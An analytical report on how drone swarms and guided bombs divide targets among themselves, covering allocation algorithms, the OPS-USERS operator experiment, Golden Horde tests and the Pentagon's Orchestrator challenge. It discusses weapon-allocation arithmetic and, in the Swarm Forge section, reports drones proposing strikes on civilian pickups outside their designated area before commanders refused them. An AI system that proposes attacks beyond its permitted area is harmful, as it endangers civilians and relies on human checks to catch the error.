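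Low bids usually belong to tasks that are worth little or come late in a route. The rule therefore keeps the assignments that looked best when the drones bid on them, even if the reason for doing them has gone. Suppose a drone made the group's highest bid to attack a radar that threatened an approaching aircraft, and the aircraft has since turned back. If a new target appeared, the drones would reopen minor tasks but keep the attack on the radar, unless someone also lowered the radar's value and the drones recalculated their bids. Buckman and colleagues leave the loss of drones to future work.

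A group can also save computing by collecting new tasks and allocating them in batches. In their study of computing time, Lott and Honary released new tasks four at a time. When tasks arrived about every 13 seconds, robots reached the new ones 20 to 24 seconds later on average than with immediate release. With HIPC, the average time to reach a new task rose from 14 to 34 seconds, or only to 21 seconds when no task could be held for more than ten seconds. In four matched missions with HIPC, a much slower processor and more frequent arrivals, batching cut the average time by 39%. Batching by number alone can also delay an urgent target until three trivial ones have arrived.

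### Communicating only when something changes

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* reduces radio traffic by having robots negotiate only when one of four things happens:

- A robot has built a new bundle.
- Its bid on its main task has changed by more than a set amount.
- It could outbid the current winner of a task by more than a set margin.
- Too much time has passed since it last negotiated. This interval grows when there are few conflicts and shrinks when there are many.

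The margin required to outbid a winner, like the 1.05 factor in the search munitions, stops the group from changing its plan for a tiny improvement.

The method was tested in a simulated rescue mission with 20 robots and 100 victims. Each victim could be rescued by only some of the robots. The totals cover 50 runs.

| Method | Messages | Victims rescued |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 21,725 |
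| Ordinary bundle algorithm | 271,415 | 21,756 |
| Bundle algorithm with new control software, negotiating at fixed intervals | 81,153 | 32,807 |
| Event-triggered, with the same control software | 27,853 | 31,800 |

The event-triggered version sent 90% fewer messages than the ordinary algorithm and 66% fewer than the version with fixed intervals. Its extra rescues seem to come from the control software, because the fixed-interval version had them too. The ordinary algorithm hardly did better than robots that never communicated, so the mission is a weak test of coordination. This may explain why losing 30% of the messages did no visible harm to the event-triggered version, which rescued 32,287 victims.

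When drones send fewer messages, each lost message matters more. Suppose a network loses 30% of messages at random. A drone that sends its bid once has a 70% chance of getting it through to a neighbour, while a drone that sends it in three rounds has a 97% chance. Sao and colleagues prove that fewer broadcasts leave the allocation unchanged, but they assume a connected, static network. A commander may still prefer fewer messages to keep the drones hidden.

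The rescue simulation also tested permanent losses by giving each robot a 0.1% chance of failing for good at every step after the first 500 seconds. The event-triggered version still rescued 29,556 victims, 7% fewer than without losses. Reassignment was fairly easy because another robot with the right equipment could take over a victim. A group that lost its only drone with a suitable warhead would be unable to replace it in this way.

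The new event-triggered control software let a robot retry a failed action without consulting the others. When half of all actions failed, it rescued 28,623 victims, compared with 9,763 for the ordinary algorithm. Retrying is obviously right in a rescue, but if the action were a strike, the same rule would authorise a second attack.

### When a bid is wrong

The basic algorithm cannot check whether a bid is right. Suppose three drones should bid 6, 5 and 4 for a launcher, but the third scores targets out of 100 while the others score them out of 10. The third drone bids 40 and wins. It will probably win every other target it bids on, up to its bundle limit, even if it is the farthest away. An operator who looks only for conflicts will see nothing wrong. A drone whose bids are ten times too low would sit idle and look as if it were being held in reserve.

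A faulty sensor, an old software version, another contractor's scoring rule or enemy interference could make a drone bid wrongly. Wrong bids can also stop the group from agreeing at all. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (2014) checked a formal model of such auctions and found that they never settle under some combinations of rules, and that repeated rebidding can block agreement.

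*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that existing resilient allocation methods handle failures and uncertainty but don't directly address someone manipulating the information used to assign tasks. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that multi-robot task allocation lacks authentication and guarantees against faulty or hostile members.

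The available remedies each cover part of the problem:

- **Authentication** shows that a message came from a genuine member of the group. A genuine drone with the wrong scoring rule would pass.
- **A limit on bids** could reject any bid above the target's full value. It would stop the bid of 40 for a launcher worth 10, but not a bid of 9 that should have been 4.
- **Comparing plans with predictions** is part of HIPC. A robot that repeatedly departs from its teammates' predictions is temporarily left out of their planning, but they still respect its claims, so a wrong bid can still win.
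- **Trust scores** let robots give less weight to suspect neighbours. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots estimate trust from the physical communication channel. They misjudge one another more often at first, and the designer has to trade speed against the quality of the agreement.
- **Tokens** can limit how long a faulty robot does damage. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a system in which such robots run out of tokens and lose their influence.
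- **Human approval** is the approach of *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026), which has an operator countersign changes of role. That requires a link to the operator.

Any rule for excluding faulty drones can exclude a working one. If only one drone can identify a supposed launcher as a school bus, its bids will differ from the other drones' bids and it may appear faulty. Someone has to decide in advance how much disagreement justifies ignoring a drone.

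### When the commander is out of contact

The best argument for letting the allocator make these decisions is that a commander without a link can't reassign anything. If the group waits for orders, a lost drone's targets stay unassigned and the others carry on with an outdated plan. The simulations suggest that groups can manage without a commander's help. In the study of bundle length, the robots finished all 10,800 of the main missions, even though they lost a quarter of their messages in half of them.

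This argument is convincing for searching, relaying messages and checking damage, where a mistake mostly wastes time. It also has force when the target is a launcher about to fire, but it is much weaker when the target is a bridge that will still be there after the link returns.

A commander can also decide before take-off what the group should do if the link fails. The silence timer, bundle limit, number of assignments to reopen and margin for outbidding a winner are all set by then. In these studies, researchers chose such values to reduce travel, messages or computing, or to improve a simulated score. A commander could instead specify that the group should attack the launcher even if another drone may already have done so, but leave the bridge alone until contact returns.

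Changing those instructions later is harder. If the commander can reach only A and B, an order to spare the launcher will stop A but not C, which will attack the launcher from the other side of the ridge.

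## The OPS-USERS experiment: letting an operator change the weights

Even with a working link, a commander can change a group's priorities in flight only if the software has a control for it. Clare, Cummings and colleagues at MIT built such a control and tested it with volunteers in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). Some operators could change the planner's objective function during a mission, while others worked with fixed weights.

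The idea came partly from complaints in an earlier experiment with the same simulator, in which the planner frustrated about 35% of participants. One wrote that the planner "doesn't have same priorities I do", as quoted in Clare's master's thesis on the same research, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010).

### One operator and four vehicles

OPS-USERS stands for Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance. One person supervised a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles divided their tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm. The three unarmed vehicles searched for ten hidden tanks and boats and tracked the ones they found.

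The operator alone identified each target as hostile, friendly or unknown and approved every weapon launch. They also gave each target a high, medium or low priority and could mark areas to search, but could not assign a task to a particular vehicle.

A button flashed whenever the planner found a plan that scored at least 5% better than the current one. The operator could accept the new plan, reject it, or drag a neglected task into it to see whether the vehicles could fit the task in.

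### Five aims, one of them a permission

Clare and colleagues split 30 participants into three groups of ten. The first group had fixed weights that favoured completing many high-priority tasks. The second could select one of five aims at a time, and the third could select any combination of them.

| Aim | Effect of selecting it | Weight when selected | Weight when not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
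| Area coverage | Vehicles explore new ground, ignore the operator's search areas and stop tracking known targets | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Search and loiter tasks | Vehicles search the operator's areas, and the armed drone circles where the operator wants it | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Target tracking | Vehicles track known targets | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Destroying hostile targets | The armed drone attacks tracked hostile targets once the operator approves | 1.0 | 0 |
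| Fuel efficiency | Vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Operators chose which aims mattered by switching each one on or off. They could not adjust the weights, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. The designers set the weights instead, making a selected aim count 20 times as much as an unselected one. They chose these values after pilot tests, looking for behaviour that operators would find intuitive.

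The zero weight on destroying hostile targets matters because even a small weight can cause an attack. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of each aim's weight times the share of that aim the plan achieves, and an operator has selected only tracking. One plan tracks every known target, leaves the armed drone circling, and scores 1.0. Another plan also attacks every eligible hostile target. If destruction had a weight of 0.05, the second plan would score 1.05, and the planner would propose it. The armed drone took no part in searching, so it would often have had no competing task.

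An attack with a weight of zero adds nothing to the score. The designers had in effect made destruction a permission and left the other four aims as preferences. But the permission was in the same list as the preferences, and the operator could grant it with a click even if the rules of engagement did not allow attacks.

### Orders that the panels could not express

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders were always to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new rules of engagement arrived in a chat window every five minutes:

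| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Do not destroy hostile targets. |
| 5–10 | Search the south-east and south-west. Second priority: track known targets. Do not destroy hostile targets. |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third priority: destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

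Several of these orders rank the aims, but neither panel let operators do this. After ten minutes, an operator with the combination panel could select tracking, fuel and destruction, but all three then had the same weight. With the single-aim panel, selecting tracking ruled out the attacks that the orders now allowed. The operator had to select destruction to permit them, and that cut the weight of tracking to 0.05.

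This probably explains much of the difference in how often operators changed the aims. Operators limited to a single aim made 28.3 changes per mission on average, or one every 42 seconds. Those who could combine aims made 12.4, or one every 97 seconds.

### Results

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the targets they found, the time they tracked targets or the number of hostile targets they destroyed. But with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

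| | Fixed weights | One aim | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing orders | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Questions answered correctly, constant orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Questions answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Own performance, rated out of 5, constant orders | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
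| Own performance, rated out of 5, changing orders | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| People who destroyed a target while this was forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The single-aim group did best in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when the orders gave it the one clear aim of finding new targets. Together, the groups found 11% more targets in that mission than in the one with constant orders. Frequent reminders of what mattered may have helped, but the targets may also have been easier to find.

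The combination group had better situational awareness, as measured by questions about the mission and by how accurately people relabelled unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They also answered some chat messages faster than the fixed-weight group, which suggests that the panel did not overload them.

The evidence on situational awareness is fairly weak. The scores are consistent with two questions per mission, so 95% would mean that nine people answered both correctly and one person missed one. Clare also counted about 36 statistical tests in the study, enough to expect about two false positives. The difference in situational awareness is not significant under a stricter threshold that allows for this. The combination group rated its own performance and confidence higher than the fixed-weight group did, and those differences do pass the stricter threshold, as does the difference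 in the number of changes.

### Forbidden attacks and refused attacks

The rules forbade destroying hostile targets in the first ten minutes of the mission with changing orders, but three operators, all in the single-aim group, each destroyed one during that time. The planner scheduled attacks only if someone had selected destruction, so each of them must have selected it and then approved the launch. Both of the simulator's safeguards against a forbidden attack therefore depended on the same person.

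Clare and colleagues suggest that constantly switching between aims made mistakes more likely, though they also mention inexperience, poor training and poor design. If the panels had made no difference, there would still have been about a 9% chance that all three violators were in the same group. The result is a reason to keep permissions separate from preferences, but it can't show how often trained operators would make this mistake.

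Nobody in the fixed-weight group broke the rules, but their planner kept proposing attacks while the rules forbade them. In the approval window, operators could only approve the attack or relabel the target as "unknown". According to Clare, all ten operators refused an attack this way at least once, and nine did so at least twice. There was only one such refusal in all the missions of the other two groups.

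These operators had to record a false identification to obey an order. The designers had assumed when they built the window that attacks on hostile targets would always be allowed. Many operators did not change the label back when attacks became legal, so Clare left this group's count of destroyed targets out of the results for that mission. In a real force with a shared map, other units could see the false label and not know that an operator had already identified the target as hostile.

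### Why operators felt they had to trick the planner

One participant in the combination group, which had the most flexible panel in the experiment, complained that "a lot is hidden from me" and added, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Across all three groups, 53% of participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with some of the planner's choices.

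Some of these choices may have been right, since a vehicle that looked idle might have needed to refuel soon. But the planner didn't show why it had left a task unassigned, and Clare recommended adding such explanations.

Three of the 20 people who could select aims said that the planner seemed to favour some aims over others, although they knew that all selected aims had the same weight. Clare thought a fault in the planner might be the cause, but the way it measured each aim could also explain this. Suppose the group knows of five targets, and one vehicle could either track one more of them or search 3% of the map. Tracking would add 0.20 to the score and searching 0.03, so the planner would choose tracking even if the operator had selected both aims, each with a weight of 1.0, to show that they mattered equally.

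### Judgements that the formula left out

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned a mission for several drones. Some versions of the software had sliders for the weights of target value, risk, missiles used, distance and mission time. Participants were told to maximise target value and minimise mission time. The best plans by those two measures came from a version in which people could not change the weights.

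Participants confirmed afterwards that they had applied their own risk tolerances. The sliders made the plans worse only if risk should not have counted. Suppose one plan destroys targets worth 100 points but will probably lose two drones, while another destroys targets worth 90 points and loses none. A measure based on target value ranks the first plan higher, but a commander with few drones left might well choose the second. The six participants gave the highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control. They had up to 15 minutes to plan, whereas OPS-USERS operators had to decide in seconds.

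Clare's thesis describes a similar study by Bruni and Cummings, in which people paired Tomahawk cruise missiles with missions. Ranking the criteria to adjust the weights produced no better plans than a more manual method, but took fewer steps. In *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, Thomer (2007) designed the controls and displays of a route planner for military aircraft to help users understand the algorithm and judge how far to trust it. The design improved performance and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans.

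Researchers at Southampton and Nottingham universities and their colleagues let people override individual assignments instead of changing weights. In their experiment, reported in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer et al., 2015), 20 pairs of participants supervised six simulated drones searching a disaster area. In half the runs, three drones dropped out one after another. The software assigned drones based on travel time, task priority and how well each drone suited the task. If someone assigned a drone by hand, the software kept that assignment and rearranged the others around it.

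Pairs found about as many targets with the allocator as they did when assigning every drone by hand, with fewer mouse clicks and less planning time before launch. They still overrode about five assignments per run. The person in charge of planning reported a higher workload with the allocator when no drones dropped out (35.2 against 28.9), but about the same when some did (29.9 against 31.0).

One participant said that the allocator "does not know what tasks we want to prioritise". Some pairs sent two drones to an important area in case one dropped out, a precaution the allocator's formula did not include. Another participant wanted to tell the software in advance what to do if a particular drone was lost.

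In *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, Gupta, Borst and Mulder (2022) gave 16 people drone delivery problems in which no plan could satisfy every constraint. In a rescue mission, participants tried to get medical supplies to as many people as possible, even if that meant sacrificing drones. A planner that treated every drone's return as a fixed constraint would have ruled out any plan that sacrificed a drone.

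In the earlier OPS-USERS experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared people who worked with the planner against an operator who accepted every plan. The people changed about a third of the plans and found up to 50% more targets, because they could direct vehicles to distant areas that the planner's short search paths did not reach. But the comparison used only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed the plans as often as instructed, and those nine were also the best performers.

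Those nine destroyed no more hostile targets than the obedient operator did. Once someone had labelled a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it until permission to attack arrived, which left little to decide. This result is weak evidence about attacks in which a commander has to weigh the risk to bystanders or the loss of the drone.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a test in which operators reviewed plans that a language model had made for a drone swarm. When they flagged a problem and gave a brief correction, the system produced a successful new plan in 97% of cases. Missions took 463 seconds on average, compared with 1,295 seconds when people coded them by hand. Operators can use words to express a ranking that they could not express through the OPS-USERS panels, but the 97% figure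 doesn't include mistakes the operators missed.

In *MOSAIC* (2026), one operator supervised a team of robots exploring the area around a simulated lander. The operator was responsible for the overall risk to the mission, including keeping several robots from entering the same dangerous area. The operator could therefore make a decision about exposure and loss without anyone having to express it as a weight.

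Other tests covered different skills. Participants in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) brought an average of 20 of a simulated swarm's 25 members into a pen by herding them, compared with 10 by direct control. Six expert pilots monitored and rerouted drones in *FleetScape* (2026), and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) tested how online volunteers coped as the number of drones changed. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single written instruction into a reconnaissance mission and found the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. Its developers plan to test how well users detect its errors but have not yet done so.

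*Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) simulates robots rescuing swimmers and leaves changing the weights during a mission to future work. Different weights offered a choice between more rescues and fewer near misses when the robots used the newly trained behaviours. But with the older behaviours, one setting was best on both measures later in the mission, so an operator with a panel for changing the weights would have had no useful choice to make.

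### What students can show about commanders

The participants in the 2012 experiment had an average age of 21, most were students, and only one had any military experience. Clare argued that nobody was yet an expert in supervising several vehicles this way, and that military experience had not affected performance in the earlier experiment. But participants with military experience in that experiment had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and none of the nine people who worked with the planner as instructed had served in the military. Officers might use the panels differently, or ignore the planner more often.

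Students can still reveal faults in the design of the interface. Like the students, an officer with the single-aim panel would have to switch back and forth to follow a ranked order, and one with the fixed-weight planner would have to relabel a target to refuse an attack. The experiment also shows that people can learn to use such a panel in about 45 minutes.

The experiment shows much less about how commanders set priorities, because the participants received theirs through the chat window. They translated these priorities into the five aims, which is closer to the work of an operator or a junior staff officer. Twenty minutes is also too short to test boredom or fatigue. The researchers offered a $100 gift card for the best performance, while a real operator who made a forbidden attack could face an investigation.

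The simulated sensors never missed a target or reported a false one, and none of the five aims covered the loss of a vehicle. Clare and colleagues chose the aims because they matched the results they planned to measure, but a commander may care about others. For example, an officer could not have selected saving half the missiles for the next day as an aim. The officer could have saved them by refusing some of the launches, but only by relabelling the targets as unknown.

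## Weapons programmes from Golden Horde to the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The MIT researchers published the weights in their planner, so anyone can work out why it proposed an attack. Organisations that build real weapons publish much less, usually just how many weapons took part, who gave the order and what happened to the targets. To identify the allocation method, a reader would also need to know what information the allocator receives, how it scores an allocation and how it settles conflicts. The word "swarm" doesn't provide these details, because it could apply equally to drones that run an auction, drones that obey a central computer and drones that an operator has assigned one by one.

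### The first Golden Horde test

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme for guided bombs that communicate after release and divide targets among themselves. The Air Force selected it in 2019 as one of its Vanguard technology programmes, as Scott (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes. Engineers fitted Boeing's Small Diameter Bomb with a radio, a processor loaded with the cooperation software, and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

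The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* gives this account of the first drop, on 15 December 2020:

1. Before the flight, a mission planner loaded a set of constraints, which the laboratory calls rules of engagement.
2. An F-16 released two bombs, which made radio contact with each other.
3. Their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The bombs consulted the rules and determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target.
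4. Together, the bombs identified the two targets with the highest priority.
5. Because of a faulty software load, the resulting guidance commands never reached the navigation system. The bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

Scott called the test a partial success and blamed the messages between the bombs. According to the laboratory, the failure occurred inside each weapon after the bombs had communicated and chosen their targets, which would mean that the allocation worked. The impact points can't confirm the laboratory's account, because the bombs would presumably have landed in the same places without choosing targets.

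The laboratory discloses who set the priorities, which many programmes don't. It doesn't explain whether the planner entered a ranking or numerical values, or whether a commander approved them. It also uses "rules of engagement" in an unusual sense, because the bombs' rules determined which target came first. This mixes permissions with preferences, as the OPS-USERS panels did. A planner who is allowed to reorder the targets for one mission may have no authority to change what the force is allowed to attack.

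The fail-safe location was another command decision. A bomb can't turn back after release, so someone had to choose in advance where it would land if its guidance failed. Any empty patch of ground will do on a test range, but in war the planner might choose the bomb's original target. A bomb with faulty software could then hit something that the group had decided not to attack.

### Play calling

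The laboratory calls its approach "play calling", after a quarterback calling a play in American football. A play is an established behaviour that a group of weapons can switch on or off when they meet predefined conditions. The weapons may use only plays from an approved list, so the laboratory describes them as semi-autonomous.

Golden Horde's bombs switched to a preset play by themselves once its conditions were met, so whoever wrote the conditions had decided before take-off when each play would be used. A commander could probably review a list of plays more easily than a table of weights, because an officer can accept or refuse "two bombs hit this target at the same moment" without knowing any mathematics. The laboratory's description does not cover which bomb goes to which target once a play begins, or which play the group follows if the conditions for two are met at once.

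### Bombs that assigned themselves

The clearest case of weapons dividing targets among themselves was the second Golden Horde test, on 19 February 2021. An F-16 dropped four bombs, which identified a target that had appeared unexpectedly. Following the preloaded rules, they then assigned themselves to multiple targets and struck them at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021). The Georgia Tech Research Institute supplied the algorithms.

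In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs. Two bombs hit a single location at the same moment, and two others hit separate targets in a synchronized attack. *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that Georgia Tech's timing algorithm handled both patterns without software changes.

These results are weak evidence of which allocation algorithm the bombs used. A double attack does not rule out the standard consensus-based bundle algorithm. That algorithm assigns each target to at most one drone, but a designer could list the same target twice, as the laboratory's researchers did for the search munitions.

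How the software applies a priority list could matter a great deal. Suppose a planner has four bombs and ranks three targets by priority, and each bomb has a 0.7 chance of destroying any target it attacks. Three reasonable ways of applying the ranking give three different attacks.

| How the software reads the ranking | Bombs on first target | Bombs on second target | Bombs on third target |
|---|---|---|---|
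| Values of 10, 5 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Values of 10, 8 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict order, with a 95% chance of destruction required before moving on | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Once an aircraft has released the bombs, none of them can stay in reserve. The allocator only distributes them among targets, as in the classical weapon-target formula. Whoever orders the release decides beforehand how many to expend.

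The May test also showed that a ground station could change the group's targets in flight, by sending the bombs a message directing them to a new high-priority target. Because the number of bombs is fixed, an officer who adds a target also takes bombs from others. In the first row of the table, a new target worth 20 would draw two bombs. The old first target would drop from two bombs to one, and the third would get none. The laboratory reports that the bombs could accept a new target but doesn't mention an order to spare an old one.

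The laboratory had no plan to put the technology into service on the Small Diameter Bomb and presented the tests as groundwork for other weapons. It cancelled flights with cooperative decoys and turned to the Colosseum, a testing environment that combines simulation with real hardware and substitute drones. That change was sensible if the aim was to check the priority rules, because the three flights used only 12 bombs, far too few to show how the rules work across many situations. The tests are even weaker support for the laboratory's claim that large numbers of such weapons "collaborate to overwhelm adversary defenses", because no flight had more than six bombs in the air.

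### What an Orchestrator operator says

Golden Horde's planner loaded the rules before take-off, whereas the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let an operator give orders to a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles during the mission, by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (13 January 2026) announced a competition to develop it, with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, runs the challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which works on drones in large numbers. NextGen Defense, a trade publication, reports that entries must be software only and must work with existing vehicles and without cloud access.

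Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wants operators to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. These are close to an allocator's inputs. Effects become tasks, timing becomes deadlines, and priorities become weights or tiers. The software then computes what each vehicle should do.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. The first is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. The operator names the vehicles and the formation, so the software decides at most which craft takes which place.

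The second order is for the craft to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. This leaves much more open. Suppose six boats are waiting and a suspicious vessel crosses the line. The order doesn't specify how many should respond, or whether they should follow, block or attack the vessel. An allocator that minimises travel would send the nearest boat, and one that protects battery life might send the boat with the most charge. An allocator that scores only the chance of stopping the vessel would send all six, leaving no boats to meet a second vessel.

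The software also has to turn an operator's words into numbers, and the same words can lead to different allocations depending on the numbers it uses. Suppose an operator says that a launcher is the main target but that the group shouldn't waste drones on it, and each drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying it. If the software values the launcher at five times as much as a drone, the weapon-target formula assigns two drones. If it values the launcher at twelve times as much, the formula assigns three.

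### Translating orders and making decisions

Some of the companies involved want to stay out of decisions about weapons. OpenAI joined two of the selected entrants as a partner, but its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. Several defence officials want to limit generative AI more generally to translation, The Decoder reports, citing Bloomberg. SpaceX and its AI company xAI have also entered, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026).

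There is a good case for this limit, because a translator can show the operator a structured version of the order before any vehicle moves, and engineers can test the allocator separately with orders they have written. But the line between translation and decision is not always clear. "Hold position" translates easily, while "main target" contains no number. The language model sets a weight if it turns the phrase into "worth twelve drones", but if it passes on only a rank, the allocator's programmer has set the weight.

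Having the software repeat "launcher, main target" to the operator would not solve this. A reply such as "three drones to the launcher, none in reserve" would be more useful, because the operator could object to the allocation.

### How the Pentagon judges the entries

The competition runs in stages called sprints. Companies had to enter before the first one, and only those that complete a sprint go on to the next. They had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and they work alongside military operators. DroneDJ lists five phases, which begin with software, later include "target-related awareness and sharing" and end with "launch to termination". The competition therefore seems to cover a whole attack, although the sample orders are mostly about movement.

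On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced that it had advanced the programme. The original plan was for six months, and ten had passed by then. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation focused on whether the software scales, works with different makes of vehicle and lets operators "task, manage and understand" the group. The department will publish the results when the challenge is complete.

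Understanding is the most important of these criteria for command. Donovan said that the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why". A map of the vehicles and their routes would show what they are doing, but explaining why would require, for example, a note that the second drone left the truck because the launcher's value had passed a certain threshold. Evaluators could test operators' understanding by asking them to predict what the group would do if a target moved or a vehicle dropped out. The January and November announcements don't describe such a test, the scenarios, the pass marks or any entrant's allocation method.

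The guidance is more specific about broken links. Breaking Defense quotes a requirement to show operators realistically which communications are available and how the vehicles are behaving, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the earlier ridge example, an operator whose screen showed that C and D had not received the order to spare the launcher would know that it was still in danger.

These requirements are evidence of what the Pentagon wants, not of what any entrant's software can do. The requirement to show links and behaviour doesn't cover the reasons for an assignment, so an operator could know exactly which drones are in contact without knowing what value the software assigns to a drone.

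### Five aim points for five drones

Auterion, which makes software and onboard computers for drones, has demonstrated an attack in which the operator kept most of these choices. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg article of 14 August 2026, describes the demonstration. On a farm in Maryland, five quadcopters took off and formed a V. On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's view of a Cold War tank, picked five patches of pixels on it and pressed one button. Each drone locked on to its own patch, flew the last 200 metres by itself and hit the side of the tank. The drones carried chalk instead of explosives.

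The operator in Maryland decided which target to attack, where to hit it and how many drones to use, and judged that all five were worth expending, without needing to assign a value to anything. The weapon-target formula would have based some of these decisions on kill probabilities and assigned values. With a kill probability of 0.6, a tank has to be worth more than 65 times as much as a drone before the formula allocates a fifth one. With a probability of 0.2, it has to be worth about 12 times as much.

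There were 120 ways to match five drones with five points, and the article doesn't explain whether the operator or the software matched them. The choice hardly mattered because all the drones were aiming at the same side of one tank. It would have been important if only one of them had carried a warhead able to penetrate the armour.

An earlier strike with Auterion's software is harder to classify, because two accounts of it disagree about who chose the targets and neither describes an allocation method. On 8 January 2026, in the first experiment of a Pentagon programme called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three attack drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in Florida. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Those details might have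 included which drone took which tank, or only the routes and the timing.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that drones with the company's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Those drones attack individually, so the figure is evidence about guidance, not about how a group shares out targets. Auterion has also flown two groups of 11 drones at once, which shows that it can control larger numbers.

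A similar problem arises with SwarmMaster, which the French defence company Thales has begun to test in flight. It is meant to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. That description would fit the Maryland demonstration, in which a person picked every aim point, and would also fit Golden Horde's bombs if someone had been supervising them.

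### White pickups outside the area

Swarm Forge has since grown into a competition with 27 selected companies. In a trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated operating area, an unnamed defence official told Bloomberg. Human commanders refused the targets. The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hilux trucks in the desert.

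Mistaking one pickup for another is a recognition error, and some such errors are unavoidable. The pickups' location is more relevant to allocation. If the operating area had been a hard constraint, the software would have discarded the pickups before scoring them, however confidently it had classified them as military. Perhaps the area was only a preference in those systems, or nobody had entered it, or the drones calculated the pickups' positions incorrectly. Each fault needs a different repair, and an officer who saw only the refused proposal couldn't tell which fault had occurred.

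In these trials, the system can find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice. That check worked in June, but it applies to one target at a time, so a commander can approve four genuine targets without noticing that the software has left out a fifth, more urgent one.

### The developers' case

Breaking Defense describes the present arrangement as labour-intensive, with at least one trained operator steering each drone for all but the most basic tasks. Picking aim points by hand reduces the work but takes longer as the group grows, while one spoken order takes the same few seconds for any number of drones. At four seconds per point, an operator would need 20 seconds for five drones and 88 seconds for 22. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour would cover nearly a kilometre in those 88 seconds.

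That argument is strong on speed but weaker on workload, because operators who no longer steer drones have to check plans instead. In the Southampton and Nottingham experiment, the person in charge of planning sometimes reported a higher workload with the allocator than without it. The November announcement says the Orchestrator cuts workload but gives no measurements.

The operator keeps control of the intent, as the developers also argue, but only of the parts stated in the order. An order to search a harbour by noon, for example, specifies an effect and a deadline but not how many boats the software may lose in the search.

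The department wants to use "low-cost consumable drones in mass", which suggests that the formula would assign a small penalty to losing one. But a drone's price is a poor guide to its value to the group, because the cheapest quadcopter may be relaying radio traffic for ten others.

Developers have a legitimate reason not to publish such numbers. An enemy who knew how valuable a target must be to attract a second drone could disguise a launcher as something worth slightly less. This doesn't justify hiding the numbers from the commander who orders the mission, and the lack of public information doesn't show whether commanders can see them.

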